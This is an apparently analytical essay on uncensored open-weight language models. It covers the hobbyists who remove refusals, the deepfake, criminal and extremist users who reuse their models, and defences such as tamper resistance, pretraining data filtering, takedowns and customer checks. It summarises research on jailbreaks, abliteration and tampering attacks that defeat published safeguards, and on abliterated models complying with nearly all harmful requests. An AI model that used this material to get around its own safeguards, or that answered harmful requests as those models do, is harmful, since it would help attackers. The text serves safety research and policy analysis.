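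The trial provides limited evidence about what a community would add, because everyone in it worked alone. Participants could read discussion forums but couldn't post, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for help. The trial therefore shows how people did without a community, but it had no group with a teacher for comparison. A patient instructor might have raised the 6 per cent a great deal or hardly at all.

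More than half of the people without language models managed to grow cells using websites and videos, which is evidence against assuming that a teacher is essential. Many biologists think people learn this skill from a mentor, and the researchers had expected it to be difficult. Almost everyone failed at cloning and virus production, so if a community had something to teach, it would be those skills. But people who could teach them would form a laboratory group, and swapping language models would be a minor part of how they helped one another.

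Stronger models or more practised users could produce different results. Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't be used as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why image generators did get communities

People who wanted sexual images of real women formed a large community around Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models there with the tag "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. In a smaller set from Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers labelled by hand, 96 per cent of the targets were women, and some had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

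Most sharers didn't openly offer pornography, because Civitai's rules forbid sexual images of real people, but many hinted at it in tags and descriptions. The rules applied to the displayed pictures, so a model that could produce sexual images might stay up as long as its sample pictures weren't sexual.

The technology explains much of why these people needed one another. An image model can't draw a person who wasn't in its training data, even if it refuses nothing. Someone has to make an adapter, a small add-on file that lets the model depict one new subject, and 80 per cent of the celebrity models were adapters. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer, but each new target needs a new adapter, and there is always another person for whom nobody has made one.

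Uncensoring a text model is different because the model's knowledge of chemistry is the same for every user. Once someone has removed the refusals, the next person with a different target doesn't need to commission any further work. The closest parallel in text is probably an attack on a particular company, whose network no model has seen in advance. But an AI system that can explore a network gathers the information it needs as it goes, so nobody has to prepare a file on each victim.

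Pictures are also easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a face looks right, so makers get quick feedback and customers know what they are paying for. Civitai built a market on this, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 paid requests posted there between October 2023 and January 2025. People who lacked the time or skill to make something offered a reward, typically worth five or six dollars, and others competed to fill the request. Well over half of the requests were for adapters. The researchers confirmed 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, though only 24 were openly sexual. A market of this kind could hardly work for weapons instructions, since neither the buyer nor the seller could tell from reading them whether they were any good.

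There is plenty of free riding inside this community as well. Only 2,804 people had uploaded a celebrity model. About half of them had uploaded just one, while one person had uploaded 975. The roughly 34,000 models were downloaded 15 million times, so if every download counts as a use, strangers used each model more than 400 times on average. A commissioned adapter can also keep circulating long after the person who paid for it has what he wanted. Most users of deepfake models therefore depend on a specialist community without really belonging to it, and the same could be true of users of hazardous text models if such a community ever produced any.

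The contrast explains why one kind of misuse needed constant specialist work and another might not. It can't prove that nobody will form a community around weapons, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. A great many people want sexual images, but very few want to commit mass murder. People who shared celebrity adapters on a public site with about 3 million registered users took little risk, whereas conspirators in a biological attack would risk decades in prison. Either difference might account for the outcome even if text models worked exactly as image models do.

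We also see only the communities that operate in public. Hawkins and colleagues counted models that anyone could download and left out any shared privately. A careful group working on weapons would be entirely private, so its absence from public sites is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

A public community depends on a host that can restrict it. Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024 and extended a stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025, although Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests were still appearing. Even a partly enforced rule makes new adapters harder to commission, but it would not affect a text model that someone had already saved.

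The history of deepfakes also offers evidence on both sides of whether better general tools make specialists redundant. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image model that people could adapt cheaply. By December, 44 per cent of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were for depicting real people. The better general model created more work for specialists because it still couldn't reproduce their targets' likenesses on its own.

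By contrast, Hughes and colleagues recount that in early 2026 people used the image generator of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, to produce sexualised and violent pictures of real people without their consent. The generator could do this without specialist adaptation, so these users did not need Civitai's adapter makers.

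## Who is known to reuse these models for harm

Criminals use uncensored models, and when researchers have identified the model behind a criminal service, someone else had usually made it. There is much less evidence about violent extremists. Dozens of attackers and plotters have used AI, but public accounts rarely establish whether anyone had first removed the model's refusals.

The evidence comes from software built on uncensored models, from criminals' services and forums, and from cases of terrorism and mass violence. It gets weaker in roughly that order, while the potential harm grows.

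### Tools built on uncensored models

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications on its list, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. None counted as harmless, so even a program for processing documents was ambiguous if it used an uncensored model. The list could also include applications that only recommended such a model.

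The malicious group is broadly defined, covering hacking, fraud, malware and "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The collection includes 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 programs dedicated to generating malware and 92 for sexual role-play or stories. Even if all 358 of these were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 programs in the malicious group must be something else, such as chatbots.

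A language model also sorted the applications without human checks. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the non-malicious applications and missed 10 per cent of the malicious ones, the true malicious share would be 19 per cent. If both error rates were 20 per cent, the true share would be 8 per cent, or about 137 applications. If it flagged none wrongly but missed 20 per cent of the malicious ones, the true share would be 31 per cent.

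Errors on that scale are quite possible. Hughes and colleagues had a smaller language model sort cybercrime discussions by theme, then read the results themselves. About four in five of the discussions it picked out were relevant, but it put almost every one under the wrong theme. 10a Labs used a stronger model for a different task, so its error rate could be much lower. Still, a model that is good at finding relevant material can misjudge what people are doing with it.

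Lin and colleagues got a lower figure in a smaller study that used human reviewers. Two security professionals examined 1,045 GitHub projects over seven days and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of the 229, about 6 per cent, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, and none was for hacking. The two studies searched at different times with different terms, so classifier error doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is too large to treat the 25 per cent as a measured rate of abuse.

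The 10a Labs data support the more modest claim that some people have built openly malicious tools on models they didn't make. One GitHub user published a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both running on a Dolphin model, and the more popular one had 201 stars. 10a Labs found that tools like these are conventional programs. Their developers make them malicious through the instructions they give the model, the software they connect it to and the design of the interface, without altering the model further.

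In that case, the people who write the tools are the ones free riding. A public code page doesn't show whether anyone later used a tool to commit a crime.

### What criminals run

Lin and colleagues looked more directly at criminal services. To find uncensored models, they used a program to map how 17,104 models and their training datasets were derived from one another. They could then infer that a model was uncensored if its training data came from a known uncensoring dataset, even if the model's page didn't mention refusals.

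The team identified 11,598 models as uncensored, tested 84 and confirmed that all 84 were. On average, the tested models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, and 89 per cent of those about malware.

Lin and colleagues' definition of "uncensored" is a problem because it includes any model without proper safeguards, whether somebody removed them or they were never there. Their most-downloaded model is Mistral 7B, an ordinary base model with almost 20 million downloads. Mistral released it without any moderation, so no hobbyist had to remove any.

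Seven of the ten most-downloaded models on the list are original releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. They have about 73 million downloads, or about 40 per cent of the roughly 179 million implied by the average for the whole list. People download base models for research, teaching and commercial products, so the download figures can't show the demand for the hobbyists' work, let alone how much of that demand is criminal.

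The models' descriptions give a better idea of what their producers intended. Producers advertise only 413 of the 11,598 models for offensive cybersecurity, compared with 3,446 for sexual role-play.

To find out who uses the models, the team collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and judged 188 to be plausible candidates. They then looked for the model behind each one in its settings pages, users' online discussions and the data it sent over the network. They identified the models behind only 65 of the 188, and 52 of those 65 used at least one uncensored open model.

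Sexual role-play was again the most common use, offered by 37 of the 52. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat both as malicious, although sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is often lawful. It is much more serious when it involves children, as it did on Muah.AI, a role-play service with over 14,000 active users. Muah.AI forbids scenarios involving child sexual abuse, but some users disguised them to get around the rule.

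Muah.AI also shows that a service may need to do little to the model itself. Hartford had already made two Dolphin models compliant, and a redistributor had made compressed copies that were easy to run. Muah.AI offered these copies under new names, which Lin and colleagues think it did to hide where they came from. It charged subscribers from $19.99 a month.

In about 85 per cent of the malicious services, the model's advertised purpose closely matched what the service sold. The operators apparently chose suitable existing models and seldom had to make their own. They also paid little attention to licence terms, since 25 of the 52 applications used models with restrictions on commercial use.

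Other criminal services used different methods to get a model that doesn't refuse. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by Lin and others, examined services sold in underground markets and obtained working samples of nine. The table combines examples from both studies.

| Service | Model behind it | How the model became willing |
|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model | The seller used a jailbreak |
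| FreedomGPT | An uncensored version of Llama 2 | The service used a ready-made model |
| WormGPT, as advertised | GPT-J, an early open model | It never had refusals to remove |
| Muah.AI | Two Dolphin models | Hartford had already removed the refusals |
| WhiteRabbitNeo | Its own cybersecurity models | The company trained them itself |

Sellers' claims about their models are unreliable. Lin and colleagues, citing an advert, list EscapeGPT among the services that reportedly ran on GPT-J, but *Malla* reports that the service's network traffic contained requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The seller may have switched models or never had the one advertised.

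Only the last two rows involve lasting work on a model that we can attribute to a named producer, and WhiteRabbitNeo isn't straightforwardly criminal. It began as an open-source project for penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues found people on cybercrime forums asking for free access to it. These people did want to free-ride on specialists, though ones from the security industry.

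The forums also show how someone without much skill finds a model. Lin and colleagues narrowed 16,106 listings from three underground forums to 32 about uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to the paid criminal services and recommended 60 ready-made models in total. A newcomer could therefore use hobbyists' models instead of a specialist one, but still benefited from a criminal community's advice on where to find them.

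This activity is not a mass movement. Hughes and colleagues found that cybercriminals had mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that discussions of WormGPT never exceeded 25 at a time. Until late 2024, developers regularly advertised new models supposedly customised for crime, and many forum members asked to use them for free. Security companies have publicised these products heavily, but they also sell protection against them, and Hughes and colleagues warn that they have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

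Criminals stick to mainstream chatbots, which can refuse them, even though free models won't. Much of their work involves requests that give no grounds for refusal, such as translating an email or fixing a web page, and the mainstream products are usually better at these jobs. Hughes and colleagues do find encouraging signs that guardrails limit some new harms, so refusals evidently hinder certain tasks. People who need help with those tasks have the most reason to look for an uncensored model.

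At least one group clearly departs from the pattern of using ready-made models. Hughes and colleagues cite research on communities that share child sexual abuse material, whose members retrain models themselves, both to get around restrictions and to adapt the models to their own purposes. Like the makers of celebrity deepfakes, they want something that a general model doesn't provide even after its refusals are removed.

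There is fairly good evidence that hackers and fraudsters use models other people have made instead of making their own. But it comes from services that were careless or public enough for researchers to trace, and a gang that had quietly made its own model would be hard to find. The evidence also concerns crimes far more common than mass murder.

### What extremists have done with AI

The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism has tested how models respond to would-be attackers and also keeps a record of real cases. The two are easy to confuse because its press release *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports results from both.

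Tech Against Terrorism collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models in a pilot of its counter-terrorism benchmark. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. Tech Against Terrorism judged that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

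Two of the 27 were abliterated models that other people had made and shared, the kind a free rider would download. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If the responses were evenly divided, each figure is based on about 92 of them.

The other 25 models didn't do very well either. Even if every response from the two abliterated models was usable help, the rest must have given usable help more than a quarter of the time for the overall figure to reach a third. Two Mistral models ranked at the bottom alongside the abliterated pair. Presenting a request as research, without changing its technical content, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent.

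Many would-be attackers could therefore get a good deal of help without an uncensored model. Someone interested in explosives has much more to gain from one than someone planning to use a knife, because the models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

The benchmark covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed. It didn't involve any terrorists and measures what someone could get from a model by asking.

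Tech Against Terrorism tracks more than 30 public incidents in which AI acted as an operational assistant. They involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. It doesn't report that any of the attackers used a model with its refusals removed. The incidents also include mass violence without a terrorist motive, and AI didn't necessarily help cause every death linked to them. The cases therefore aren't evidence of harm from uncensored models, though they are easily mistaken for it because they appear in the same press release as the abliterated models' results.

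The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) describes three incidents from 2025. In January, a man who had used generative AI in his planning died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas. In May, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used generative AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school. In June, New York police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET cautions that AI's effect on any of these incidents is hard to determine.

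WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with the guardrails in place. GNET (2026) cites research indicating that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and designing explosives. That doesn't necessarily mean the groups recommended uncensored models or that their followers took the advice.

The reports that do mention uncensored models are anecdotes. WXXI News passes on a claim, found by the Counter Extremism Project, from someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room who said he had used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. He may have been boasting, or he may have meant a jailbroken chatbot. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls. This is a small example of how a would-be scammer could free-ride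 on a general tool, but the exchange doesn't show whether he used it or whether the calls worked.

NCITE (2026), the counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, showed members of Congress what unrestricted models can do and described the event as firsthand experience of how terrorists exploit them. Researchers were operating the models, so the demonstration can show that misuse is possible but doesn't add to the known cases.

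### Would a terrorist choose one?

With so few cases, much of the argument is about what terrorists are likely to want. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They start from the idea that a tool's uses depend on its users as well as its design. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind drivers when their parking would run out, could also set off a bomb.

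Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists are inventive but seldom work at the frontier of technology. They look for things that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to get. Generative AI meets some of those requirements, and it clearly speeds up propaganda and research on targets. Beyond that, Glazzard and colleagues find mostly hypothetical scenarios. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious operational capability. During the years when governments were warning about cyberterrorism, terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles, and nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

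Glazzard and colleagues also worry about overstating the threat. Time and money spent on an imagined catastrophe aren't available for ordinary counterterrorism, and public alarm can push governments into bad decisions. They cite the fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like cheap, simple and adaptable tools, they should like an abliterated model on a private computer. Its use is also hard to detect or stop, because no company can read the requests or close the account. He is most concerned about people who radicalise themselves, for whom many small pieces of help and encouragement could add up.

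Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that some abliterated models respond to the idea of building a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social connections. Glazzard and colleagues are more doubtful. They regard radicalisation as a messy social process and say nobody has yet shown how a chatbot could automate it.

Hadley's reply is strongest on surveillance. Glazzard and colleagues themselves suggest that terrorists may be avoiding AI partly because the authorities could be watching, and running a model on one's own machine removes that worry. But Glazzard and colleagues also mention that terrorists may have little operational need for AI, which a private model wouldn't change. The two sides disagree largely about which obstacle matters more, and the known cases don't settle the question.

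Hadley also credits a single tool with advantages that rarely occur together. A model small enough for a laptop makes more mistakes, and using a stronger one on rented machines or through a hosted service again involves payments and a provider who might notice something. The terrorists' list of requirements also includes reliability, and a person who can't check a model's answers may reasonably decide not to risk his life or freedom on them.

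A terrorist who prefers whatever tool is at hand has no reason to look beyond the chatbot already on his phone if it answers enough of his questions. This suggests that uncensored models will appeal less to the typical terrorist than to the rare one whom chatbots keep refusing and who is careful enough to fear being watched. Someone planning a biological attack would probably fit that description better than someone planning to drive a van into a crowd.

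Neither side expects terrorists to build their own models. CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that they will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms, with effects that accumulate gradually. Broekaert and Clarke, who study Islamic State's use of technology, likewise think AI only moderately worsens the likelier scenarios, such as propaganda and planning, but they find that it makes the worst cases more severe. A forecast about typical terrorists therefore offers little reassurance about hazardous users, who are by definition the worst case.

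### Why cases would be hard to see

After an arrest, investigators can ask a chatbot company for the suspect's conversations. If the suspect ran a model locally, neither its developer nor the hobbyist who altered it has any conversations to hand over. The download may leave a trace, but it looks the same as thousands of downloads by people who wanted to write fiction.

Investigators would usually learn that a suspect had used one of these models only by finding the model or saved conversations on a seized computer, or by hearing about it from the suspect. Police may still not establish whether the model had been altered, since the file's name may not show it. If they do, they may have no reason to say so publicly. Court cases come months or years after the conduct, so we can't learn much from today's record about tools that became easy to use in late 2025.

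All this biases the known cases towards hosted chatbots. Suppose the public learns of half the plotters who use a hosted chatbot, and which tool they used, but only one in twenty of those who use a local uncensored model. If 20 plotters used each, we would expect to know of ten hosted cases and one uncensored case. An analyst who took those cases at face value would conclude that ten times as many plotters used hosted chatbots, when the numbers were equal.

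Under the same invented numbers, finding no cases at all would be some evidence that no plotter had used an uncensored model, but far from proof. If each of 20 plotters using these models had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, there would be a 36 per cent chance of finding none of them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there were 20 such plotters or none should, after finding no cases, favour none by a little under three to one.

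Secret use and no use would both leave few traces, so the scarcity of known cases isn't evidence of hidden activity either. Mass-casualty attackers are very rare, and most who try anything as ambitious as a biological weapon would probably fail, as nearly all the novices did at much easier laboratory tasks. We should therefore expect few known cases even if uncensored models are a real help to the few people who want them for this purpose.

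People can use uncensored models in private, but a successful biological attack with thousands of casualties would be hard to miss. The lack of one is better evidence about what would-be attackers using these models can accomplish than about whether they exist. That evidence also comes from the past few years, when most models were weaker than those anyone can download now.

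## Which safeguards would end the free ride

An uncensored model is useful to a dangerous user because the original model already had the relevant knowledge and a hobbyist could easily remove its refusals. A safeguard ends the free ride if the user still needs someone who knows the hazardous field even after the refusals are removed. Some safeguards that are worthwhile for other reasons don't do this.

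### Refusals that last

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's parameters. If developers could train refusals that survived anything a hobbyist did, general tools would stop working. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. One, called TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. Another, SEAM, is designed so that harmful retraining damages the model's general ability.

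These defences tend to perform better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors often report that their defences resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams have attacked the defences, the best have lasted only several hundred steps of retraining.

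Inconsistent testing is part of the problem. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to fix it in *TamperBench* by putting 21 open models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to eight billion parameters, and five were versions of a Llama 3 model with defences added by other researchers. An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test.

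All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 after tampering. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness on average.

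A worst-case score suits the question of free riding because if even one producer in a thousand finds a method that defeats the defence, everyone else can download the resulting model. The limit on lost ability also fits, because hobbyists have no reason to publish a ruined model.

The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. On one model, a carefully tuned defence reduced the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a business that weakens its own model's safeguards by accident, but it would not stop a hobbyist who is trying to remove them.

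Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, offer an explanation for these failures. The defences they studied are based on the assumption that an attacker will teach the model harmful behaviour by retraining it. But a pretrained model already contains a lot of potentially harmful knowledge, so the attacker may only have to get it to answer. Kuo and colleagues tested defended models with two simple, well-known methods that involve no retraining.

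An eight-billion-parameter Llama model protected with SEAM answered at most 2 per cent of the harmful requests in each of three test sets. After the more effective of the two attacks, it answered between 73 and 96 per cent. These figures probably overstate what a free rider would get, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 altered variants answered it, and a free rider would probably download just one. When Kuo and colleagues used separate requests to pick a single variant in advance, that variant answered 58 and 84 per cent of the requests in two of the sets but only 8 per cent in the third. A determined producer could presumably find a better variant.

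TAR resisted the attack better. On one test set, the same attack raised the share of answered requests only from 5 to 26 per cent. On another, the paper gives two different figures for what seems to be the same attack, 33 and 77 per cent, so it is unclear how much better TAR is. But TAR also makes the model perform much worse. In the TamperBench study, Llama 3 with TAR scored about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, though some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

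Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that can be added to the others and reduces the success of the attacks they tested by 10 to 20 per cent. That would slow hobbyists down but not stop them from publishing working models. Casper and colleagues think that anyone with enough data and retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the work onerous. Safeguards don't yet make removing refusals onerous enough to matter.

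### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals reveals very little if the model never learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and, for the others, first removed documents that seemed related to biological weapons.

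The filter looked for documents containing at least two terms from a technical list. The strict version removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a second program kept the harmless ones during the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which the FAR.AI study also used. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, so the smallest Llama model's 55 per cent in the FAR.AI study may reflect very little biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

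On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general abilities weren't noticeably worse. They also resisted retraining on up to about 300 million tokens of related biology text, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid those earlier defences but didn't give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

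These models had no refusal training, so their scores show roughly how capable they would be after a hobbyist's tool removed any refusals. The FAR.AI formula multiplies knowledge by willingness. A hobbyist can raise willingness almost to 1, but the result stays low if the model has little knowledge.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging, since halving several biology datasets seemed to make little difference. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, which makes their results difficult to compare.

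The extent of the filtering probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents and a filter has the same independent chance of catching each one.

| Share of relevant documents caught | Chance that the fact disappears completely |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Models often have to be trained on a fact more than once to learn it, so a real filter doesn't have to be quite this thorough. But removing half of the documents would still leave nearly every common fact in the data. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

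More precise filters might reduce the waste. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the finer filter did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

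Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents instead gave a ratio of about one-thirtieth. If the trend continues, filtering would most hold back the largest models, which a dangerous user would most want. But the strongest open models are hundreds of times larger than any in this experiment.

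In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. They filtered medical text out of the data, then periodically used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, a model trained only on the filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered one. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many.

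The ratio is impressive, but the amounts are small. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the first is about the length of one short novel and the second about twenty. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at neighbouring subjects. By Glarou and Jaggi's measure, its performance fell about a seventh as much on biology questions as on medical ones.

### Would field knowledge become the barrier again?

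Restoring a model's missing knowledge takes computing power and suitable text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right text and knew how to retrain a model.

The text may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on a research collection of 24,453 documents, a fairly harmless stand-in for truly hazardous material. Its makers had spent over $200,000 on that and related datasets and tests. A truly hazardous collection might take even more expertise to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle, but they say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to its effect on a model.

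If filtering works as claimed, it would bring back the need for a specialist. Unlike removing refusals, restoring the missing biology takes someone who knows which material matters and can tell whether the model has learned it. Hobbyists have little reason to do this work, since a model can write violent fiction or test a company's network without detailed virology. Their tools would still work for their own purposes but would be much less useful to the dangerous user.

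Respectable scientists might also restore the knowledge for their own work and share the result. Glarou and Jaggi restored medical knowledge using ordinary published research, so nobody had to write anything new. For weapons, the strength of the barrier depends on how much of the missing knowledge appears in respectable papers that other people have good reason to use.

A dangerous specialist could also share a restored model, and others could then free-ride on it. Filtering would make the first restoration harder but would not stop people from copying the result. Users may therefore depend on a specialist producer again without each having to join a community. That producer would take a much greater risk than a hobbyist does, because a model retrained specifically for biological weapons is hard to explain away.

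Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information its user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack in the study.

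This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little if a person can find the right paper by searching, because he could have read it himself. But a technical paper may be useless to a novice until something explains it to him. Human experts are also better than other people at finding answers online, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models that already know a field, though they know of no test of this in large models. The user of a filtered model would probably have to know more about what to look for, which is itself knowledge of the field.

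The barrier is weaker still where the missing data is public and easy to identify. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences. These models have no refusals to remove, and biologists usually publish them openly. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their performance on other tasks about the same. Retraining the largest model, which has three billion parameters, restored its performance on viral sequences and cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

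Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They found some evidence that data controls could work, since their models didn't readily become good at the viral families missing from their training data. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, and people have copies.

Filtering is a more plausible answer to biological weapons than to cyberattacks, because some hazardous subjects are much harder than others to separate from useful ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer could leave out much of virology and still have a useful general model, but it is much less clear that they could remove the skill of attacking computers and keep the skill of defending them.

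### Taking models down

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete an uncensored model or close its producer's account. 10a Labs argues that deleting the originals does little to reduce supply, because so many copies survive elsewhere. Three accounts made just over half of the compressed copies, and 10a Labs regards this redistribution stage as the narrowest point in the supply.

The profile and models of one of those three, the second-largest redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. The account had made 936 copies, about 11 per cent of the total. 10a Labs says that its output persists elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the 936 copies it found. The removal is therefore better evidence that a large account can disappear than of how much of its work survives.

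Acting against redistributors would mostly inconvenience ordinary users. Thousands of people know how to compress a model, so others could replace the missing copies. A determined person could also rent a larger machine and run the producer's original model.

Deleting every model that has had its refusals removed would still leave the removal tools and the unaltered open models, so people could make new modified models within days. A host would also have to delete the tools and somehow deal with the copies already on people's computers.

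Sites that host very large numbers of models can also struggle to identify those that break their content rules, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers have developed methods to infer which model another came from using the parameters alone. These could help a host recognise a renamed copy, but most descendants of a model are harmless, so the host would still have to test whether each one refuses harmful requests.

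Takedowns can still reduce casual use, and they matter more for models that need constant replacement, such as those depicting particular people. But a dangerous user is likely to be more patient than the average visitor and needs to find only one copy.

### Checking who rents a model

A company that rents out an uncensored model could check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. These controls depend on running the computer that hosts the model, so they can work even if the parameters are public.

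Such checks could preserve much of the benefit to legitimate users. A firm that tests network security could prove that it exists and show that its clients have given permission. It could then use a model that doesn't refuse, while the service kept enough records to investigate misuse. Abliteration.ai advertises to such firms but has no robust identity checks.

How much the checks help depends on what customers can do without the service. For a model that runs on a laptop, the checks achieve almost nothing. For the strongest open models, anyone they stopped would have to rent suitable machines and set up the model, instead of spending a few minutes in a browser. That takes some computing skill but no knowledge of weapons, so a person who managed it would still be free-riding. The company renting out the machines might also see only an ordinary customer running an ordinary language model.

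Checks would probably work best against impulsive or unskilled people, who may be common in fraud and small-scale violence. They would work less well against someone who had been planning a biological attack for months. If only some services adopted checks, that person could also use one that hadn't.

### The case for leaving the tools legal

Governments could try to ban removal tools and uncensored models altogether. Most of the people affected would be hobbyists, novelists and security testers, who mostly use the models lawfully. Governments would also have to enforce the ban against producers who use pseudonyms and live in many countries. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified several times in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for any harm.

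Safety researchers also need these tools. TamperBench tests how well refusals hold up by trying to remove them, and the FAR.AI team had to remove refusals from ten models to find out how dangerous they were without them. Open models also let outsiders study systems close to the frontier without a company's permission, as happened after DeepSeek R1 was released. A ban could exempt approved laboratories, but much of this work comes from students and small groups.

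The most serious objection is that a law against removing refusals would strengthen Weidmann's complaint that a few organisations decide what is acceptable. Governments can pressure those organisations, and an uncensored model can be the only way to get a straight answer about a subject that a government has told developers to avoid.

Filtering raises the same concern more strongly, because a user can remove a refusal he dislikes but can't easily recover knowledge that the model never had. *Position* (2026), which accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, points out that a developer can use data filtering to suppress any information it considers unwanted. Someone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can also influence other models trained on it without their developers knowing.

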